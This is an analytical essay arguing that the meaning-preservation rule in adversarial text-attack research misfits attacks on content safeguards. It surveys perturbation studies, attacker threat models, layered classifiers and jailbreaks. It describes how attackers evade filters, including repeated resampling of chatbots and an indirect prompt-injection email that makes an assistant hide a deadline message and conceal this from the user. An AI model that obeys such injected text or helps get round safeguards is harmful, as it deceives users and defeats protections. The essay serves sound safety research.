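# Why the meaning-preservation assumption misfits adversarial attacks on content safeguards

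## Adversarial inputs, content safeguards and the meaning-preservation rule

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model might name the object in a photograph, decide whether a film review is favourable, or screen messages for threats. Much of the research on such inputs also requires the attacker to begin with an ordinary text or image, called the starting input, and alter it so that the new version looks the same as the original or, for text, means the same. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introduction to an open-source library of attacks on language-processing models, distinguishes an adversarial example, which is any input designed to fool a model, from an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to a harmless input that makes the model misclassify it.

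The meaning-preservation rule has good uses, but it fits content safeguards poorly. These safeguards are the filters, moderation classifiers and refusal training that companies use to stop people from posting or generating harmful content. A misuse attacker, meaning someone who controls the input and wants to get harmful content past a safeguard, does not have to preserve meaning.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A safeguard usually needs only two, allowed and blocked, so it can make two kinds of error. It can block something harmless (a false positive) or let through something it should have stopped (a false negative). Attackers who want to misuse a model look for false negatives, while false positives inconvenience everyone else. The two trade off against each other, and companies sometimes accept more false positives to reduce false negatives. Anthropic's *Redeploying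 Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the company's Claude Fable 5 model, in which classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more routine coding work. Companies can also act to reduce false positives. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

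### From images to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a very small change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, though a person could hardly tell it from the original. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately.

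These outputs count as mistakes because, as Szegedy and colleagues put it, a small perturbation cannot change what category of object an image shows. A photograph of a bus with invisible noise added still shows a bus, so a network that labels it an ostrich is wrong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow original search with a single step. Their method works out which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in its direction. A simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, although people could still read the digits. The method was fast enough to produce altered images in bulk, and the team trained the network on them to make it more robust. Nobody had to label these images by hand, because a rule gave each one the label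 of the original image it was made from.

Because the change was small, researchers already knew the correct label for each altered image, however many they generated. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted change to a natural one.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early work, lists three differences between images and text. First, pixel values vary continuously, while words are discrete, so a word can't be moved a hundredth of the way towards another. Second, readers notice a changed word or letter when they would miss a changed pixel. Third, a tiny edit can alter what a sentence means. Deleting one "not" can turn a complaint into a compliment, whereas changing a single pixel doesn't turn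 a cat into another animal. The third difference matters most, because it means researchers can't assume, as they can with images, that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked what an adversarial example in text would be, since two different pieces of text are never truly indistinguishable. Researchers had by then given two main answers, which *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) labels visual and semantic imperceptibility. Visual imperceptibility means the new text looks nearly the same as the original, as when two letters in a word are swapped. Semantic imperceptibility allows visibly different wording as long as the meaning stays the same. In practice, attacks were usually meant to preserve meaning. This was the aim of every type in a selection of published attacks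 that Morris and colleagues tabulated, which ranged from misspellings to whole-sentence paraphrases.

For text, the requirement that a change preserve meaning therefore replaced the requirement, used for images, that it be too small to notice. Morris and colleagues explain that many attacks include this requirement to ensure that the correct output stays the same, but they also give a counterexample. If a classifier distinguishes Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer even though the meaning is the same. Researchers strictly need only the weaker property of label preservation, which means that the correct classification doesn't change. Meaning preservation is a convenient proxy that they can try to enforce automatically with similarity thresholds, though those thresholds have problems too.

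A second reason for the rule concerns human readers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes perturbations as changes subtle enough to escape human detection. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests this with people, measuring whether they still classify the altered text correctly and whether they suspect that a computer has altered it. These are the right things to measure if an attack depends on a reader noticing nothing odd, but attacks on real systems may not depend on that. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complained that most work on text attacks mixes up several purposes, including security, evaluation and explaining how models behave, and argued that security work should start from what real attackers want. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of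 the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

### Where the safeguards sit

A request to a chatbot typically meets more than one safeguard. An input filter screens the request before it reaches the model, the model is trained to decline certain requests, and an output filter screens what the model writes. If the user posts the result on a social network, the platform's moderation classifier checks it too.

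*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the request before it reached the guarded model and another to check the answer while the model was producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save money, the final system screens all traffic with a cheap check and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system.

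Other companies sell or publish similar components. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies document, lists input checks, output checks and "tool guardrails", which inspect the model's use of outside software, in OpenAI's toolkit for developers. The toolkit supplies only the framework and the application's developer writes the rules, so two products with the same named safeguard may behave quite differently.

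It helps to know which layer blocked a request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports this for Jev, a filter placed in front of a language model. In one configuration, Jev blocked 517 requests from a standard collection of harmful ones, and 181 unsafe requests from a second test set that mixes dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous. It also blocked 24 of the harmless ones. The model refused only three more of those, so the filter caused nearly all of the 27 false positives. Someone who looked only at the whole system's refusals might well have blamed the model.

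Platform moderation works at a far larger scale and on content that people wrote, filmed or generated elsewhere. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that in most categories the company's systems find over 90% of violating content before any user reports it, and that most removals are automatic. People still make the hardest decisions, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own channels, so mistakes number in the tens of millions. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. It also leaves out harmful posts that platforms missed, since the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

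### A reworded review and an unwanted message

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. A sentiment classifier correctly labelled the review negative, with 78% confidence. The attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "horrifying", "kids" to "youngsters" and "considered" to "regarded". The classifier then labelled the review positive, although no reader would take it as positive.

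The attack did not need access to the classifier's inner workings. It tried near-synonyms, kept the versions that moved the score in the desired direction, combined them and tried again. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews sampled while changing about 15% of the words on average. The team asked 20 volunteers to read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the sentiment of the original. The volunteers also rated how different each pair was on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and their average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call that a small difference, though it is near the middle of the scale.

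Now let the meaning go. Replace "terrible" with "wonderful" throughout and the classifier will very likely label the review positive, and it will be right. There is no error to report and nothing to learn about the classifier's weaknesses. The whole finding consists of a gap between what people read in the text and what the classifier makes of it, and that gap exists only while people still read a bad review. (This is also why the remaining 7.7% of responses matter. Where a reader no longer sees a negative review, perhaps the classifier has a point.)

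The other case involves a person who wants to frighten someone through a messaging service that filters threats. The filter blocks the first message, so the sender writes a different threat in different words, and this one gets through. A researcher applying the usual rule, as with the film review, would discard the second message because it does not mean what the first one meant. But the sender still got what they wanted, because the recipient received a threat.

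An attacker may not start from an existing message. Gilmer and colleagues show an image advertisement that a spammer created from scratch to evade filters, and point out that the idea of a starting point does not apply to it. They also recall an older distinction from spam research between a sender who wants to get any message through and one who wants to get a particular message through. The second sender has something to preserve. A person reposting a specific banned video is in that position, although even then the audience may tolerate cropping and other obvious changes. Because attackers differ in how much they must keep, it is worth sorting them on that basis before testing anything.

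A threatening message must still carry its payload, the content or function that makes the attempt worth the trouble. If the sender softens the message until it threatens nobody, the filter is right to pass it and the sender has gained nothing. But the payload is a property of the message that arrives, so one can check for it without knowing what the sender tried earlier or how closely the message resembles an earlier version. With a chatbot, the check applies to the model's answer, because that is where the harm lies. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to withhold, can take any form as long as the answer contains that content.

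If every harmful message counts as a very large perturbation of every other, the old framework still applies, but the starting input and the distance from it no longer restrict which messages count as attacks. Suppose an engineer collects a thousand known threats, generates meaning-preserving rewrites of each, and finds that the filter catches them all. This is good evidence about those threats and their close variants, but the test didn't cover new threats that a sender might make up.

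Three things built on the meaning-preservation rule therefore need re-examining once attackers may change the meaning of an input. The first is the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Some existing threat models may no longer describe a realistic attacker. The second is the metric. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated condition, so it depends entirely on that condition, which for text has usually included a similarity check. The third is the certificate, a mathematical guarantee about how a system behaves on every input in a stated set. Many such sets consist of the near neighbours of one starting input, so it is unclear which guarantees still hold against an attacker who can start from any input.

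## What the meaning constraint does in text-attack research

A classifier makes a mistake when its output differs from the correct label. Write x for an original text, x′ for the altered version, f(x′) for the label the classifier gives the altered version, and y(x′) for the label it ought to have. An attack has exposed a mistake when

f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

The difficulty is that nobody knows y(x′). Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced an attack called TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Against BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify text, the attack needed more than 1,100 queries for an average long film review. Paying people to read and label every version would be hopeless. The label of the original review, y(x), comes with the dataset, so researchers borrow it. They use a second program,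 S, to score how close the two texts are in meaning, and accept the altered text only if

S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold they choose. Then they assume that y(x′) = y(x). Attacks normally start from texts that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = y(x) as well, and a computer can look for mistakes without human help. It needs only f(x′) ≠ f(x) and a high enough similarity score. Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example in this way, and the correct label does not appear in their formula. They treat agreement with human labels as a further requirement, which they checked afterwards on a sample.

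Suppose a dataset labels the review "This movie is so good" positive, and a classifier agrees. If an attack changes "good" to "tasty" and the classifier switches to negative, the classifier is wrong, because the review is oddly worded but still praise. Now suppose the attack inserts "not" instead, giving "This movie is not so good", and the classifier switches to negative. The classifier is right, because the correct label has changed too. If the similarity check lets this pair through, the experiment records a correct answer as an error. Worse, a classifier that ignored the "not" and stuck with positive would be counted as resisting the attack.

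The constraint therefore depends heavily on whether S detects a reversal of meaning. Most similarity models turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the two lists, with 1 as the highest score. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice in text attacks, on the same review. Changing "good" to "tasty" scored 0.89, and changing it to "bad" scored 0.90, so any threshold that accepts the first change also accepts the second. They attribute this to how such models are trained. The models learn largely by predicting text from its surroundings, and because "good" and "bad" appear in much the same surroundings, the model places them close together. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic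 and leaves out negation.

### Four kinds of constraint

Researchers have required attacks to preserve more than meaning. Morris and colleagues sort the requirements into four categories and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
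| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Digits and symbols replace letters |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered to a reader | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Only the semantics constraint is meant to protect the label. A complaint with a grammatical error is still a complaint. Whether grammaticality and non-suspicion matter depends on the attacker, as examples from Morris and colleagues show. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs it to be grammatical, but someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know the file has been altered and don't mind.

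A program can measure overlap exactly by counting changed characters, but a small count doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes attacks on an image generator that could change at most two characters of a caption. Some turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop". The generator correctly drew what the new captions described, so the researchers counted these attacks as invalid and concluded that such tests also need a constraint on meaning.

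### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

An edit can preserve a text's meaning without preserving its label, and vice versa. In the "why" and "wherefore" example, the label changes but the meaning doesn't. This could happen with any classifier that sorts texts by style, such as by formality.

How much meaning an edit can safely change also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues discuss textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Swapping "kid" for "girl" therefore changes the correct answer here, though it would rarely affect whether a film review is favourable.

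Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did the opposite, changing the meaning while keeping the answer. They tested systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway. When the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, such additions cut the average score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved ones.

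The altered paragraph contains information that the original did not. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrase on purpose, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. To make sure the correct answer stayed the same, they constructed each extra sentence so that it did not answer the question, and crowd workers removed any that contradicted the original answer. A classifier whose output changes when a word is replaced with a synonym is too sensitive to wording. Jia and Liang's attack exposed the opposite weakness, in which systems treated a sentence that merely shared words with the question as if it answered it. A test that allows only meaning-preserving changes cannot reveal that weakness.

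### How often attacks kept the meaning

Jin and colleagues checked TextFooler's output by taking 100 altered texts from each of two tasks and giving each task to two judges. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for entailment. Later studies that used more judges or asked more pointed questions found much less favorable results.

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues. They sampled 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten crowd workers per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a pass mark of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack 2.70. In one failure, a "riveting" film became "baffling" and its "romantic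 ride" became a "sappy motorbike". The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. The workers also often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the same point on the scale.

The same study used LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, and found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts. This count is only a rough guide to what readers notice. In the survey for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants reported new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%.

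Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges on average roughly agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar check. On three sets of reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over the earlier attack came from looser constraints. With equal constraints, the earlier attack's search method did slightly better. Differences between published success rates from this period therefore partly reflect differences in thresholds.

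Some of the lost successes were valid. Herel and colleagues asked five annotators, all native or highly proficient speakers of English, to rate pairs of texts from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning, and accepted pairs that averaged at least 2.5. They report that up to 70% of the examples should be discarded, though the proportion varied with the data. Removing the rejected pairs cut TextFooler's success rate from 96.4% to 41.5% on short film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on longer Yelp reviews. The loose version of the attack therefore still produced acceptable examples for about 41% of the film reviews, while the strict version, using the same encoder, succeeded on 0.3%. On those reviews, the higher threshold removed most of the good examples along with the bad ones.

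*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* is the broadest of these studies, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts. Participants gave altered reviews the original label 71.86% of the time. The researchers interpret the remaining 28% as cases in which the attack changed how people understood the text, but participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Agreement with the original label ranged from 55.4% for two of the attacks, which is close to chance, to 87.5% for another. Participants suspected computer involvement in 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals.

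This survey also shows that a review can keep its label, and still be recognisably bad, after losing much of its meaning. For one attack, participants gave the original label 86.8% of the time, nearly as often as for untouched reviews, but rated how well the attack preserved meaning at 2.09 out of 4, where 2 stood for "somehow".

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue that only people can judge whether an altered text keeps its original label. Their crowd workers saw the original sentiment in 69% of the reviews TextFooler altered at the stronger of two settings and the opposite sentiment in 21%, compared with 86% and 6% for unaltered reviews. Xu and colleagues say the attacks in a way "cheat" by flipping the sentiment.

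Some published figures are far higher, but they measure different things. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve meaning. They estimated this figure from people's judgements of individual word substitutions. That is a demanding standard for a sentiment classifier, because a wrong word or two often doesn't change the text's label.

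*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built from fourteen attack methods, puts the invalid share at around 90%. But automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before human annotation, because the examples did not fool other models or changed too many words. An example that fools only one model may still preserve meaning. Of the examples that reached human annotators, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. These last figures are closer to those in the other studies.

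Synonym attacks drift so far because many of their replacements are synonyms for a different sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined an attack that takes its replacements from a thesaurus. The thesaurus lists "urge" under "recommend", which works when a travel agent recommends staying at home but makes nonsense of "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 words that the attack swapped, only about 20% were replaced with synonyms for the sense the sentence required, and 75% with synonyms for another sense. A program identified the senses, so these percentages are approximate.

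### When the similarity model makes the mistake

If an altered text passes the similarity check and changes the classifier's output, either the classifier or the similarity model may be at fault. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses the term "first-order" for examples where the similarity model correctly accepts the text as having the same meaning and the classifier gets it wrong. In a second-order example, the similarity model wrongly accepts a text whose meaning has changed, regardless of the classifier's output.

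In the paper's example, an entailment model is given that two bearded men sit side by side, and it correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changes the second sentence to say that two women are standing. The model now correctly predicts a contradiction, but because the similarity score is 0.93, an automatic test would record a successful attack.

To see how common such cases might be, the study ran two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds. One swapped in synonyms to fool a classifier. The other targeted the similarity model by replacing at least three words with their opposites and looking for sentences that still scored above the threshold. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often. The paper infers from this that most published examples may be genuine errors by the classifier. The inference is weak because the experiment compares two different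 searches and does not count how many of the synonym attack's successes had changed the meaning. The human studies did count such changes, and some found them in a majority of cases.

Researchers have since used large language models to check similarity. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses one to rate each pair of original and altered texts from 1 to 10, and describes the threshold as a "knob" that trades attack success against closeness to the original. *LBA* (2026), which presents a new word-substitution attack, uses GPT-4o to check whether altered texts keep their label. Between 61% and 66% of altered film reviews did, depending on the attack, so attacks still often change the label.

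The newer judges can come close to human agreement. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two of them on 529 pairs of reviews in which someone had edited what the review said about food or service. The better judge agreed with the majority of human workers 92% of the time on whether each aspect was the same in both texts, about as often as one worker agreed with the rest. The study's acceptance rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, but it also rejected half of the edits that people had considered correct, partly for faults such as poor fluency that the human labels did not cover. A stronger judge makes the borrowed label more trustworthy, but researchers still have to choose between accepting some bad examples and rejecting some good ones.

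### What the constraint is good for

Researchers still use the constraint despite these problems because it lets them test a classifier on thousands of new texts without labelling any of them, then run the same test on the next classifier. When the labels carried over from the original texts are wrong, they usually make classifiers look weaker than they are, as Wang and colleagues point out. This bias is tolerable in a first check, provided that someone reads a sample of the results.

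The labels matter more if researchers train a classifier with the altered texts. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of film reviews, the classifier became less accurate on ordinary reviews. Adding 825 examples from the stricter version instead raised accuracy slightly. Neither group of examples made the classifier noticeably harder to attack.

Consistency across paraphrases is also valuable in itself. A filter that blocks a threat in one wording and allows it in another has a fault, and a pair of texts that differ by one synonym shows exactly where. The idea applies beyond classifiers, including to language models that grade long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between such answers, tests these models with synonym swaps and small spelling changes. These edits should not change an answer's quality, but they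 affected the grades, and spelling changes did more damage than synonyms.

All of these uses concern how a model behaves on texts close to ones with known labels. The similarity score supplies the label for a text x′ that nobody has read. Once a person or a reliable program can label x′ directly, the test can return to f(x′) ≠ y(x′) without the score. The score is not evidence of what attackers want, and a misuse attacker has no reason to stay within a similarity threshold. *From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges that a stricter threshold lowers the measured success rate even though the rejected texts "may still fulfill the adversary's objectives".

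People find it hard to preserve meaning even when instructed to. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), participants rewrote statements to mislead a classifier and were told to keep the original meaning. A separate group of 349 people judged the results, and the researchers excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites for straying too far from the original meaning.

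## Threat models sorted by what the attacker must keep

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, the set of inputs an attacker is able or allowed to submit. They describe five action spaces, which differ in who chooses the starting input, what the attacker must preserve when changing it, and whom the result must fool besides the machine.

| Action space | Who chooses the starting input? | What must survive? | Which people must it fool? |
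|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker | Everything a person could notice | Anyone comparing it with the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker | The particular content, such as one person's face | Nobody |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look or sound of a genuine input | Anyone who sees or hears it |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker, who may not need one | A payload of the right kind, such as a working virus | Nobody |
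| Unconstrained input | The attacker, who may not need one | Nothing | Nobody |

In one example of a content-preserving attack, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a system that detects copyrighted video. The pirate has to show that particular match because it is the one viewers want to see. But the viewers also want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen.

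An example of the non-suspicious input setting is a group of people banned from a building, who succeed if any one of them gets past its face-recognition cameras. Guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any member of the group can use any disguise that looks like a real and mostly uncovered face, because the guards never compare it with the face underneath.

Malware is content-constrained. Its author can write the program in any way, as long as it runs and does its damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no such constraint and can hold anything up to the camera.

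An attacker's action space, the set of inputs they can submit, doesn't determine which errors help them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with a face-recognition system that controls entry to a secure building. An intruder needs the system to mistake them for someone with access, because being mistaken for anyone else won't get them in. Similarly, a misuse attacker benefits only from a false negative, where the safeguard classifies harmful content as harmless.

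### Four attackers and what each must keep

Someone reposting a particular banned video is in the same position as the boxing pirate. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives Facebook's account of what happened after a terrorist streamed his attack live. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they appeared, so roughly one in five of the copies it found had got past the upload check. The company counted over 800 visibly different versions. A core group kept re-editing the video to defeat the matching system, while many other people altered it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screens. When the picture had changed too much to match, Facebook tried matching the soundtrack.

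These reposters do have to preserve meaning, in the sense that their own goal requires the footage to stay recognisable.

US law now includes a safeguard built around particular items. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing a duty on platforms to remove an intimate image, along with "known identical copies", within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Its guidance for businesses suggests hashing, which is computing a short fingerprint of each removed file and checking later uploads against it. An edited copy still shows the victim but may not count as identical, although the victim can report that version too. The law also covers forgeries, including those made with AI. A forger must keep a recognisable likeness but not any particular photograph, and so is closer to a content-constrained attacker than to a reposter.

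The second kind of attacker wants to post an abusive message and doesn't mind which one. Gilmer and colleagues call the image version of this attacker a "content troll", and point out that the troll can start from any prohibited image, so a defence has to cope with all of them. Only the abuse has to survive, as with the threatening message that got through on the second try. Chen and colleagues later made much the same point about text. The recipient has to understand the abuse, which is nearly the opposite of having to be fooled. Someone who wants to publish a particular person's home address falls between the two kinds of attacker, because they can use any sentence they like as long as the address is right.

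The scheme dates from 2018 and assumes that the payload is in the input, but when someone asks a language model for harmful help, the payload is in the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the old limits on attackers then serve no purpose. In image classification, the correct answer depends on the input, and replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers had to limit how far the picture could change. With a jailbreak, the model should never produce the harmful answer, whatever the input, so the input needs no limit except that, in practice, the model has to understand what the person wants. The output does need some conditions, because a user who types in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets back only what they already had.

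Attackers can also plant instructions in an email or web page that another person's AI assistant will read. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them since replaced by newer versions. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In one of the 41 scenarios, a fake marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

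The attacker composes planted text from scratch, so there is no original whose meaning it could keep. If nobody but the assistant will read the email, the attacker can write anything in the space they control. If the user is likely to open it as well, the text also has to look innocent. Most of the competition's scenarios put the deception somewhere that the 2018 scheme did not provide for: the assistant's final reply must give no sign of what had happened, because that reply is usually all the user sees. (The contestants could also read the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers seldom can, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks work in practice.)

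Of these attackers, only the reposter needs to preserve meaning, and even the reposter doesn't need the change to be invisible. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent candidate for an attack that does need an invisible change. A saboteur who wants filters to block harmless pictures makes tiny changes to photographs of landscapes or pets and posts them publicly. When strangers later upload these photographs to an AI service, its filter rejects them. The changes must be invisible because visible tampering would stop people from sharing the pictures. With full access to the filters' inner workings, the attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time across four filters.

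Even this is not quite the indistinguishable case as Gilmer and colleagues define it. The saboteur chooses which photographs to alter, and the strangers who pick them up never see the originals, so the altered photographs only need to look normal. They do have to stay harmless, because blocking a violent picture would not be a mistake. The sabotage therefore depends on label preservation, but its aim is to cause false positives, which are of no use to a misuse attacker.

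### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking any threat model against a simple attack they call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs, like the ones researchers set aside for testing a classifier, until the classifier gets one wrong. People did this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They posted its mistakes on Twitter, including a granola bar and a traffic cone, and presumably few of them knew anything about machine learning.

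Suppose a filter misses a share r of harmful inputs and the attacker draws harmful inputs at random. The chance that the first miss comes on try k is

(1 − r)^(k−1) × r,

which gives an average of 1/r tries. If the filter misses 2%, the attacker needs 50 tries on average. The chance of at least one miss in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)^n, or about 64% for n = 50.

*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an attacker who finds a classifier's mistake and then exploits it repeatedly. If the classifier has a 2% error rate and takes 10,000 submissions, the attacker uses about 50 of them to find a mistake and the other 9,950 to exploit it, so the error rate under attack is about 99.5%.

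A defence against small perturbations can make it easier for an attacker who doesn't perturb inputs to find one that the filter misses. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences made classifiers less accurate on unaltered inputs. If a defence raises the share of harmful inputs that a filter misses from 2% to 4%, this attacker needs 25 tries on average instead of 50, even though the filter may well have become better at resisting small changes.

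The r in the calculation is the safeguard's false-negative rate, which can fall even as overall accuracy gets worse. A company that retunes a filter to block more doubtful messages will probably make more mistakes in total, since most messages are innocent. But if the filter also misses fewer threats, the attacker has to search for longer. Anthropic's deliberately cautious classifiers accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed threats. A drop in overall accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that a safeguard has become easier to beat.

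The attack also needs a choice of inputs. Someone with a thousand abusive messages can try each in turn, but someone with a single banned video gets one answer from a matching system and must then start editing. The attacker must also be able to fail repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a prohibited image. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who tries disguises at a guarded entrance, risking arrest each time, with someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts until one passes a detector.

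With a chatbot, the attacker may not even need to change the input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that 42% of 50 harmful goals succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, without any wording designed as an attack. The count is informal, rests on one person's judgement, and doesn't give the chance of success on a single attempt. Still, a test that sends each request only once would miss many of these successes.

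### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises ordinary error. They reason that a classifier can only become easier to attack if it gets more of the possible inputs wrong. Goodfellow disagrees and explains why in his own subsection of the paper.

Goodfellow objects that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. The fast method he published with Shlens and Szegedy in 2014 shifts an image by a set amount in one calculable direction, so it produces one altered version of each image. These versions occupy no volume in the space of possible images, just as a point on a page has no area. Yet most undefended classifiers misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker can compute them directly. He also thinks it matters whether an error repeats reliably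 and whether the same input causes errors in other models.

He would therefore weigh ordinary error against error under attack according to how often attackers actually turn up. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) × (ordinary error) + q × (error under attack).

A defence that slightly lowers ordinary accuracy is worth having once q is large enough. Goodfellow illustrates this with three image classifiers. One defended model was better than the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another defended model was never the best choice, whatever the value of q. For a content safeguard, the weights would also need to reflect how much harm each kind of error does, because blocking a homework question is a nuisance while helping someone build a weapon could be a catastrophe.

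*A Research Agenda* adds that reducing ordinary error doesn't stop an attacker who can repeat a mistake, because one mistake is enough. To limit such an attacker to a 5% success rate over 10,000 submissions, finding that mistake would have to take 9,500 submissions, which requires an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Goodfellow doubts that many tasks allow an error rate that low, and proposes models that keep changing while they are in use. His simplest example stores every input and refuses to classify any it has seen before. He presents it as a toy, since an attacker could vary the input slightly and innocent users often send the same thing.

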